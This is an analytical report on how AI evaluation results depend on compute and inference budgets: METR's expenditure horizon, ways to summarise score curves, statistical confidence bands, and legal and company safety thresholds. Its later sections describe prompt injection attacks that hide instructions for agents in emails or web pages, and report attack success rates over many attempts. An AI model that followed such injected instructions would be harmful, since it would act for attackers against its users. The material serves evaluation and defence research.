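Many later comparisons gave humans and AI very different budgets. On PaperBench, where the task is to replicate machine learning papers, human experts scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as much time. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, agents spent at most a few dollars per run, while a human would need a few hours of work worth hundreds of dollars. joelbkr expects recent models to do much better with comparable budgets, which is plausible but not a measured result.

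METR (2026) looked for the crossover directly in *Expenditure Horizon*. An agent's expenditure horizon is the amount of money that would buy as much progress from a human as from the agent. The human is the better investment only above that amount. If the agent is ahead at every budget, there is no crossover and the measure no longer works.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. To estimate what this progress costs, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements. The six took about 142 hours and together gave a 9.8% speedup, or around 14 hours per 1%. A language model's estimates for all the contributions, adjusted to match the interviews, came to about 16 hours per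 1%. METR valued this time at $150 an hour and rounded the result to $2,500 per 1%.

METR then let six models work on a March 2026 version of the code, with up to $10,000 and five days each. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that keeps its best result can seem to have improved the code when it hasn't. To check for this, METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, sped up training by about 1.5% and 1%.

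Even if an agent beats humans at $1,000, a lab can't run it several times and add up the gains. METR's explanation is that agents find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run mostly finds what the first one did, while humans keep finding new things at a fairly steady rate. The agents mostly tried adjusting settings, although the contest's maintainer praised some of their ideas, such as GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. The maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

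The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. It also changes which model is ahead, because a cheaper human matches the agents at an earlier point on their curves. GPT-5.5 has the longer horizon in the first row and Opus 4.8 has it in the other two, though METR describes the order of the two models as roughly preserved. Each model had only one run, so luck could explain either order.

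The first and last rows are also the least reliable. At $150 an hour, $120 buys 48 minutes of work, while the improvements in the interviews took between 5 and 40 hours each. A human with so little time would probably achieve nothing, so METR's straight line for human progress overstates it there. In the last row, $14,400 is more than the $10,000 limit on a run, and the result seems to be based on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have made no further progress with the extra money.

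The cost comparison could be off in either direction. The agents' budgets include GPU time, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, while the human figure covers only labor. METR also considers its setup wasteful, so agents might reach the same results for less. But one contributor spent about 500 more hours on background thinking over the year. Spread over 18 records, that adds about 28 hours each, which would roughly double the human cost. METR also compared humans with agents working alone, so a human assisted by an agent might do better than either at any budget.

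### Rankings that held at every tested budget

In the NanoGPT comparison with humans, neither GPT-5 nor Opus 4.1 made real progress at any budget up to $10,000. Humans were therefore ahead throughout that range, if one accepts METR's steady rate of human progress.

A ranking of two AI models can be just as stable. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much computation to train, and it scored higher on every benchmark across all the inference budgets tested. Those budgets came from running the models at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

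The size of the larger model's lead still depended on the budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per additional token as the smaller one, so its lead grew. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more per token and the gap narrowed. If that trend continued, the smaller model would overtake the larger one at some budget beyond those tested, but three effort settings are too few to predict that budget.

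A model that leads when both generate the same number of tokens may not lead when both use the same amount of computation. The larger model uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token and the smaller one 3.6 billion, so the smaller one can generate roughly 40% more tokens with the same computation. The larger model leads at every compute budget only if it stays ahead when the smaller one is given those extra tokens.

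Ruiloba Portilla found the same order among many more models after grouping them by training computation. At each level of inference tokens, the groups trained with more computation scored higher. To reach 70% on GPQA, a group trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while one trained with ten times as much computation needed 111,300. The first group therefore needed about 14 times as many tokens, a difference of 1.2 orders of magnitude, although the post gives 1.4. Each point is the mean of a group's ten best models, so the order holds for those averages, and a particular model may still score lower than one trained with less computation.

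## How should results be reported across budgets?

Evaluators should publish the score at each budget they tested, how they computed it, and the range of budgets they did not test. A single summary number is easier to compare, but different summaries of the same scores can favor different systems.

### Six ways to summarize a curve

In July 2026, METR published a list of metrics for agents whose score s(b) depends on their budget b. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) also describes two of them, the score at a fixed budget (a vertical cut through a graph of score against budget) and the budget needed to reach a fixed score (a horizontal cut). The table shows five of METR's metrics, plus the area under the curve, for the two invented systems used earlier. At 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 tokens, A scores 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66, and B scores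 0.20, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.98.

| Summary | Formula | A | B | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget (10,000) | s(b₀) | 0.62 | 0.50 | All other budgets |
| Score at the plateau | s(b) where the slope drops below a limit | Not reached | Not reached | Later rises or falls |
| Budget for a fixed score (0.90) | Smallest b with s(b) ≥ s₀ | None tested | 100,000 | Systems that never get there |
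| Slope per tenfold increase | Change in s / change in log₁₀ b | 0.02 | 0.26 | The starting level |
| Utility net of cost | Largest value of s(b) − cost(b) | 0.61 | 0.80 | Users with other prices |
| Area (mean per tenfold increase) | Weighted mean of s(b) | 0.63 | 0.66 | Crossovers |

Reporting results at one fixed budget is adequate if scores level off early, or if everyone will use the system at that budget. But developers may have tuned the system for a different budget, and *Benchmarking in Optimization* warns that settings that work well at one budget can do worse at another.

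To find a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues measure the gain over the last doubling of the budget and call the curve flat if the gain is less than 1 point per tenfold increase. The result can depend on very few runs. On FrontierMath, each model had 60 runs per feedback condition, so one extra success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points, or 5.5 points per tenfold increase. A plateau also depends on the setup. All six models leveled off within 16,000 tokens on HealthBench, yet ten separate attempts did much better than one long one. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it will set by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks.

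The budget needed for a fixed score is useful for tracking falling costs, but evaluators have to decide how to count failed runs. Suppose an agent makes ten runs with a cap of 1 million tokens. Four reach the target after 200,000 tokens each, and six fail. *Benchmarking in Optimization* describes two common measures:

- Expected running time divides all the tokens used by the number of successes, which gives 1.7 million. It estimates the cost of restarting until a run succeeds.
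- PAR10 counts each failure as ten times the cap and averages over all runs, which gives 6.08 million.

With a cap of 500,000 tokens, the same agent would have an expected running time of only 950,000 tokens. Hansen and colleagues therefore treat the stopping rule as part of the system being tested.

A slope shows whether extra compute is still worth adding, but it may change from one budget to the next. B gains 0.30, 0.40 and 0.08 in its three steps, and the mean of 0.26 describes none of them well. B's slope is also steep partly because B starts so low.

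Utility net of cost assigns a dollar value to both success and compute. The table assumes that a success is worth $1 and a million tokens cost $1, so A's net utility is highest at 10,000 tokens and B's at 100,000. If tokens cost ten times as much, A's best net utility is higher than B's, 0.59 to 0.40. The formula treats every five-point gain in reliability as worth the same, but METR notes that going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%.

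The area under the curve is an average over budgets, so it depends on how the budgets are weighted. *IOHprofiler* (2018), a paper on a benchmarking tool for optimization, includes a version of this measure. If each tenfold increase in budget gets equal weight, a yes-or-no task solved after T tokens adds log₁₀(b_max/T) to the total, where b_max is the largest budget. Solving two tasks after 1,000 and 100,000 tokens therefore counts the same as solving both after 10,000. A task solved on the last token of the largest budget adds nothing, just like an unsolved task.

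### Scoring rules that hide a decline

A curve that plots the best answer so far can't fall, whatever the system does. McFadyen and colleagues score each run as zero until it first reaches its best result, and as that best result from then on.

Suppose a run submits five answers that score 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.35. A curve of the latest answer's score rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.35. Under the rule of McFadyen and colleagues, the curve is 0 for the first two answers and 0.60 from the third onward, which hides the decline. For tasks with partial credit, the rule also exaggerates the rise, because it gives the first two answers no credit.

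When McFadyen and colleagues scored the first or last answer instead, results dropped most on HealthBench but not at all on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct answer kept it.

Crediting the best answer makes sense if the user can tell which answer is best, for example by running tests on code. This is standard in optimization, where a program can measure each solution and keep the best one. *IOHanalyzer* (2020), for instance, defines the result at a fixed budget this way. Someone asking a medical question usually can't check the answers like this. A language model might be able to choose for them, and in a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, this recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks.

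Even with a check, measurement noise can look like progress. Suppose an agent tries 100 useless changes to a program, and the measured speedup of each varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3%. The best result will show a speedup of about 0.75% on average. This is why METR remeasured the agents' improvements in its NanoGPT study. For noisy problems, Hansen and colleagues propose looking only at recent solutions, such as the last 24 after 1,000 evaluations. A lucky result then eventually drops out, and the curve can get worse again.

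### Stopping a long run early

An evaluator can plot scores against budget by recording scores during one long run or by making separate runs at each budget. METR points out that the two methods are comparable only if an agent's behavior doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. An agent that expects to work for a week may spend the first day on research and have nothing to submit by evening. If it had known it had only one day, it might have finished a simpler solution.

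METR recommends telling both agents and humans their budget and the scoring rule, though it's unclear how much difference this makes in practice. Separate runs for each budget needn't take a lot of compute. If each budget is twice the one before, all the smaller runs together use less than the largest.

Computer scientists make a related distinction between contract algorithms, which must be given their running time in advance, and interruptible ones, which can be stopped at any point. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) describes Russell and Zilberstein's 1991 method for turning the first kind into the second, which is to run the algorithm repeatedly and double its budget each time. With runs of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the last run finishes after 15,000 tokens in total. Someone who stops the system just before then gets the result of the 4,000-token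 run, although a single run could have used nearly 15,000. Once the first run has finished, the total spent is always less than four times the budget of the longest finished run, and no other schedule has a better worst case.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones, but they created the short attempts by cutting off long runs, so no model worked under the smaller limit. If models would have used a short budget better by planning for it, the short attempts would overtake the long one at smaller budgets than the study found.

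### Testing at every budget

Suppose an evaluator tests a system at 20 budgets and calculates a 95% confidence interval for each score. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 intervals contain the true scores is only 36%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the budgets. Each interval then needs 99.75% confidence, which makes it about 54% wider. Restoring the original width takes 2.4 times as much data.

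Another option is a simultaneous confidence band, which contains the entire true curve with a stated probability. This is easy to calculate for yes-or-no tasks if the curve shows the share of runs that have succeeded by each budget. For n independent runs and an error probability of α, the band extends above and below the measured curve by

ε = √(ln(2/α) / 2n).

This is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With 500 runs, a 5% error probability and a success rate near 50%, the methods compare as follows:

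| Method | Margin (points) | Budgets covered together |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 95% intervals | ±4.4 | One |
| Bonferroni correction | ±6.8 | The 20 tested |
| DKW band | ±6.1 | All up to the cap |

Here the band is narrower than the corrected intervals and covers every budget. Near 0% or 100% success, the corrected intervals can be narrower. The band also requires a curve that can't fall as the budget grows, so it doesn't work for scores based on the last answer.

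Five runs on each of 100 tasks don't count as 500 independent results for conclusions about similar tasks. With one run on each of 100 randomly chosen tasks, the DKW band has a margin of ±13.6 points, and repeating the same tasks only partly reduces the uncertainty. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a method for dividing a fixed number of runs between new tasks and repeats. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the method gave narrower intervals than random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

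Small samples can produce false crossovers. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) compared two kinds of neural network for classifying news stories. The budget was the number of randomly chosen training settings that a researcher tries before keeping the best. In one sample of 25 settings, the second network overtook the first after 13 or 20 tries, depending on the estimation method, but in another sample of 25 it never did.

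Lourie, Cho and He construct bands for such best-of-k curves that are tighter than the DKW band over most of the range. At 80% confidence, these bands require about 6.25 times as many samples as the largest k of interest, or 625 samples for a curve up to k = 100. The bootstrap, a common method that resamples the existing data, fails badly at larger k. To compare two systems, they tentatively call the evidence strong if the bands don't overlap over a substantial part of the curve, and weak if only one band excludes the other system's estimate.

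To conclude that B beats A at all 20 budgets, an evaluator can test each budget separately at the 5% level, without correcting for multiple tests, and require B to win every test. If B is not better at some budget, it passes that test at most 5% of the time, so it can't pass all 20 more often than that. But a system that really is better at every budget will often fail this requirement. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting B's lead and the tests are independent, B passes all of them only about 1% of the time. A correction is necessary when the evaluator wants to identify the particular budgets where B leads.

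### Between tested budgets

If a curve never falls, its score between two tested budgets must lie between the two measured scores. For A and B, this settles most of the comparison, leaving measurement error aside:

- Between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, A scores at least 0.60 and B at most 0.50, so A is ahead throughout.
- Between 10,000 and 100,000, A scores 0.62 to 0.64 and B 0.50 to 0.90, so either could be ahead.
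- Between 100,000 and 1,000,000, B scores at least 0.90 and A at most 0.66, so B is ahead throughout.

An evaluator who can run one more test should therefore use a budget between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. The same reasoning works for noisy measurements if we replace the measured scores with the lower and upper limits of a simultaneous band.

Without assuming monotonicity, we can't infer anything from the measurements about scores at the budgets in between. B could score 0.90 at 100,000 tokens, 0 at 300,000 and 0.98 at a million. A limit on how fast scores can change would help, but only if it is fairly strict. If scores can change by at most 0.5 per tenfold increase in budget, B could still fall to 0.69 between the last two measured budgets, while A could rise to 0.90.

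The score that matters to the user must also be monotone in the budget. A best-so-far curve is monotone by construction, so it gives valid bounds for the best answer so far, but not for the last answer. Beyond the largest tested budget, even a monotone curve gives only a lower bound.

### A minimal report

Published results often omit basic information about budgets. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for the benchmarks they studied and found that 69% didn't give a token limit, 56% didn't give the number of runs per task, and 46% didn't state how many answers a model could submit. A minimal report would include:

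- The full curve, with the number of runs and a simultaneous band or corrected intervals. It should state every limit on the system, including memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the same Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 without limits on these resources than with strict ones. Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.
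- The number of tasks gained and lost at each increase in budget, with enough repeated runs to estimate how many of these changes are due to luck.
- The scoring rule: whether the first, last or best answer counts, what feedback the system gets, and whether it knows its budget. The report should also state whether each point comes from a separate run or from part of a longer one.
- The weighting behind any average over budgets, and the reason for choosing it. If the average supports a claim that one system is at least as good as another, the report should also give the mean violation, because a mean lead can hide large failures.
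- The untested range, including gaps between budgets and whether the curve was still rising at the end. Hansen and colleagues note that systems are comparable only up to the smallest budget given to any of them, so a comparison should stop there.

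## How does the risk of a harmful output grow with the number of attempts?

If a model produces a harmful output with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one harmful output in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has probability p of producing a harmful output, the probability of at least one in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is the pass@k formula with failures in place of successes. For p = 0.001, the probability is 0.1% after one attempt, 9.5% after 100, 63% after 1,000 and 99.995% after 10,000. Estimating the total risk therefore requires both the failure rate per attempt and the number of attempts. When the total risk is small, it is close to k × p, so keeping it below 1% over a million attempts requires a p of about one in 100 million.

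Confirming a rate that low takes a very large test. If m independent attempts produce no harmful output, p could still be as high as about 3/m at 95% confidence. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, discusses 6,000 failed attempts to attack an AI assistant and warns that they don't guarantee safety against a more sophisticated attacker. They don't guarantee much against equally skilled attackers either, because p could still be as high as 0.0005, and at that rate another 6,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

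### Two sets of prompts with the same average

Suppose two sets of 1,000 prompts each have an average p of 0.001. In the even set, every prompt has p = 0.001. In the uneven set, ten prompts have p = 0.1 and the other 990 never produce a harmful output. The table shows the chance of at least one harmful output.

| Attempts | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| One, with a random prompt | 0.1% | 0.1% |
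| 1,000, with a new random prompt each time | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 1,000, all with the same random prompt | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| One with each of the 1,000 prompts | 63.2% | 65.1% |
| 100, all with the worst prompt | 9.5% | 99.997% |

The average p is enough to calculate the risk only if each attempt uses a new random prompt. If people repeat the same prompt, the uneven set is much safer on average, because 99% of its prompts never fail, but much more dangerous if an attacker can find one of the ten bad prompts.

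### Multi-attempt figures in system cards

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction for an AI agent in something the agent will read, such as an email. Some developers publish the success rate of these attacks in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safety. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts in its card for Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI reported a single score in its card for GPT-5.5, and Google published no such test for its Gemini 3 models.

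The security firm Gray Swan ran the tests in the next table. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The figures for the early 2026 benchmark come from Anthropic's July card for Opus 5. Those for the mid-2026 version come from Anthropic's September *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | Benchmark | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
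|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Early 2026 | 3.1% | – | 20.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Early 2026 | 0.2% | – | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mid-2026 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Mid-2026 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – |

If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded 38% of the time within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The actual rate within 100 attempts was 63%, which suggests that the risk varied widely between scenarios and that almost every attack failed in some of them. Extrapolating from the single-attempt rate would therefore have overestimated the average risk at 100 attempts but underestimated the risk in the scenarios where the model was most vulnerable.

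GPT-5.6 Sol was about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 at one attempt and 10 times as vulnerable at 15 attempts. The first ratio is rough because the rates are rounded. The result for Opus 5 at 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% between the two cards, after Gray Swan added scenarios and attacks and Anthropic changed the setup, so figures from different cards aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic no longer reports the older benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. The newer benchmark stops at 15 attempts, so the results cover a smaller range of attempts than before.

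### From one attempt to 200

Anthropic's system cards also report tests in which an automated attacker gets 200 attempts at each scenario. They give the share of all attempts that succeeded, which estimates the average risk at one attempt, and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, which gives an estimate for 200. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a success rate of 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% at 200 when the model operated a graphical interface ("computer use") without extra safeguards.

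The gap between two systems, and even their order, can depend on which of the two measures is used:

| Test | System | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, September | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, September | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Computer use, September | Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 |
| Computer use, September | Opus 5 without reasoning | 3.57% | 4 of 14 |
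| Computer use, July | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Computer use, July | Opus 4.8 without reasoning | 6.21% | 9 of 14 |

In the coding test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 3.5 times as often as attacks on Opus 5, but they succeeded at least once in only 15% more scenarios. In both computer-use comparisons, attacks succeeded at least once in more scenarios against the system with the lower success rate per attempt. These reversals are weak evidence about which system is safer, because a difference of two scenarios out of 14 could easily be luck. The smaller gap between scenario counts in the coding test is less surprising, because neither count could exceed 40.

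The coding comparison also mostly measures Opus 4.8, an older model that answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a safety classifier flags a request as related to hacking. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in the test that got a valid response. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The results still describe the system that people use, but they're weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself.

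A safeguard can greatly reduce the success rate per attempt while only slightly reducing the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds. Gray Swan also built a stronger attacker, which succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1. Adding a detector for injected instructions cut this rate to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36.

Anthropic describes these tests as deliberately permissive, because the attacker trains on the test scenarios and real attackers risk detection if they keep trying. But according to the September card, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, which allows many attempts without repeatedly attacking one person.

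### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while users may send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate the risk at a larger scale before any failure has occurred. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, the probability that the model's output shows the unwanted behavior. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 attempts will probably look safe if we try it once, but its elicitation probability still helps us estimate the risk.

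The method works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test prompts.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare a score that high is.
4. Extend the line to estimate the threshold Q(n) that only one prompt in n exceeds.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a random sample. The line implies that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.001. Then −log Q(n) has shrunk by a quarter, so the method predicts that one prompt in 10,000 has a p of at least about 0.006 and one in 100,000 has a p of at least about 0.02.

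Jones and colleagues use these estimates to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each prompt once. The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause one.

The method was tested on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than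 it is.

The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from larger samples were more accurate, with 86% within one order of magnitude when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

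They also used the forecasts to choose between two models for generating attack prompts on a fixed budget. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better prompts but cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt as Haiku in their comparison. In one example, Haiku reached a higher maximum with ten times as many prompts, though Sonnet's prompts were better when both models wrote the same number. The forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, while always picking the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two maximums differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

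The extrapolation assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those in real use. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new applications for it. Their forecasts also vary from sample to sample because they depend on only ten scores. The tests covered an increase in scale of at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is an increase of six.

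Even if the distribution of prompts doesn't change, the sample may miss a rare type of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model fail, and the phrase is unrelated to what makes other prompts risky. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing none with the phrase, in which case the ten highest scores would not reflect this risk. About 20 in a million prompts would contain the phrase. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, which would help with both problems if developers can respond before a serious failure.

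### Does more reasoning make a model more robust?

The defender has a compute budget too. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer. They varied both the attacker's resources and the amount of reasoning, without training the models against the attacks. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring text that the attacker controlled. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained malicious instructions.

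On tasks with a clear rule, more reasoning generally reduced the attacker's success rate, often to nearly zero. It didn't reliably help with requests for harmful information, where even human graders often disagreed about what the rules allowed. Attackers could word these requests so that an answer wasn't clearly a violation, and more reasoning doesn't resolve ambiguity in the rules. In some settings, the success rate first rose with more reasoning and then fell. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum amount of computation to follow the attacker's instruction at all.

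Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when the attacker could see the intermediate reasoning, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This may be because each step of reasoning is another chance to reveal something harmful, even if the final answer is a refusal. If each step independently had a 0.1% chance of doing so, the per-attempt formula gives a 9.5% chance of at least one harmful step in 100 steps and a 63% chance in 1,000.

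*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra inference compute does more to protect a model from attacks when the base model is more robust, and that model size doesn't explain the difference. It proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the training data. If so, a little training on attacked examples would make later reasoning more effective, but models with weak defenses would gain the least from longer reasoning.

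Anthropic's 2026 cards show mixed results for newer models. The table gives the share of successful attempts without extra safeguards against prompt injection.

| Test | Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.0% | 17.4% |
| Web browsing | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 40.3% |
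| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.9% | 84.9% |

Reasoning helped Opus 4.8 in coding and hurt it in web browsing, so neither result would have predicted the other. The July card showed almost no effect of reasoning on Opus 5 in computer use, but Gray Swan later found that its runs labeled "without thinking" had used reasoning. The figures above for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 come from the corrected September runs.

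These tests only compare reasoning with no reasoning. If the attack success rate rises and then falls with more reasoning, as Zaremba and colleagues sometimes found, a short reasoning budget could be less safe than either setting.

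## Should safety thresholds be set at each budget or in aggregate?

A safety threshold should usually have two parts: a limit on total expected harm and a cap on the risk at each budget. A model can stay under the total limit and still be very dangerous in the hands of the few people who can afford a large budget, so each budget needs its own cap. Those caps aren't enough on their own, because moderate harm at every budget can add up to a great deal. Existing laws and company policies mostly don't choose between the two. They set thresholds for training compute or for a model's capabilities, and capabilities depend on the inference budget.

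### Legal thresholds

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission can also add a model because of its capabilities or impact, and it must amend the thresholds when they no longer reflect the state of the art.

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold for AI models at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, according to *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Senate's page for the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).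 Both laws require developers of models above the compute threshold to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and publish how they assess them, if the developers have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Both state laws define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition doesn't specify a probability or an attacker budget, so a developer could apply it at each budget or in aggregate.

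None of the numeric thresholds counts the compute that people use to run a finished model. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more inference compute. Doing this for every task would be very expensive, but someone could increase the compute for only a few important tasks, perhaps by a factor of 100,000.

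Ruiloba Portilla's post partly defends training thresholds. It examines a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and finds that the gains from extra inference tokens level off in every period studied. Ruiloba Portilla and Ord disagree less than it might seem about how many extra tokens make up for less training compute. In Ruiloba Portilla's GPQA data, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 14 times as many tokens. If that rate held for three tenfold steps, about 3,000 times as many tokens would make up for a 1,000-fold difference in training compute, which is fewer than Ord assumes.

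The disagreement is about whether the gains continue that far. Ord also expects plateaus, but points out that companies keep finding ways to use more compute before reaching them. Ruiloba Portilla's data fit this too, since the number of tokens at which scores peak has mostly grown over time.

Neither author wants to abandon training thresholds. Ord suggests regulators could add a lower one, such as 10²⁴ operations, for models later trained for heavy inference use, although this would complicate a simple rule. Regulators could also rely more on capability tests with large inference budgets. Ord thinks EU law allows this but SB 53 doesn't. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to account for inference compute.

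### Company frameworks

Anthropic's policy has moved toward measuring total risk. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy tied capability levels to the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February and introduced Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all its deployed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in effect since July 8, keeps these reports and includes rules for external review. Calculating a total across models requires some assumption about how much compute people will use, though it isn't the same as calculating a total across budgets.

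In 2024, Anthropic also disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N sampling, though it considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low. In one area, it hadn't designed its evaluations to establish the "6x scaling buffer" in its policy, a safety margin for further growth in training compute. Ord cites an estimate that increasing inference compute tenfold can improve performance as much as increasing pre-training compute by a factor of 3 to 10. At that rate, a tenfold larger inference budget could use up most or all of a sixfold margin without further training.

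OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that could lead to severe harm. It treats the result of any single round of capability testing as a lower bound, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. But it gives each model only one level per category. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three models in the family, including the cheapest, as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's obligations under the EU AI Act and, unlike the Preparedness Framework, relies on legal compute thresholds. By August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

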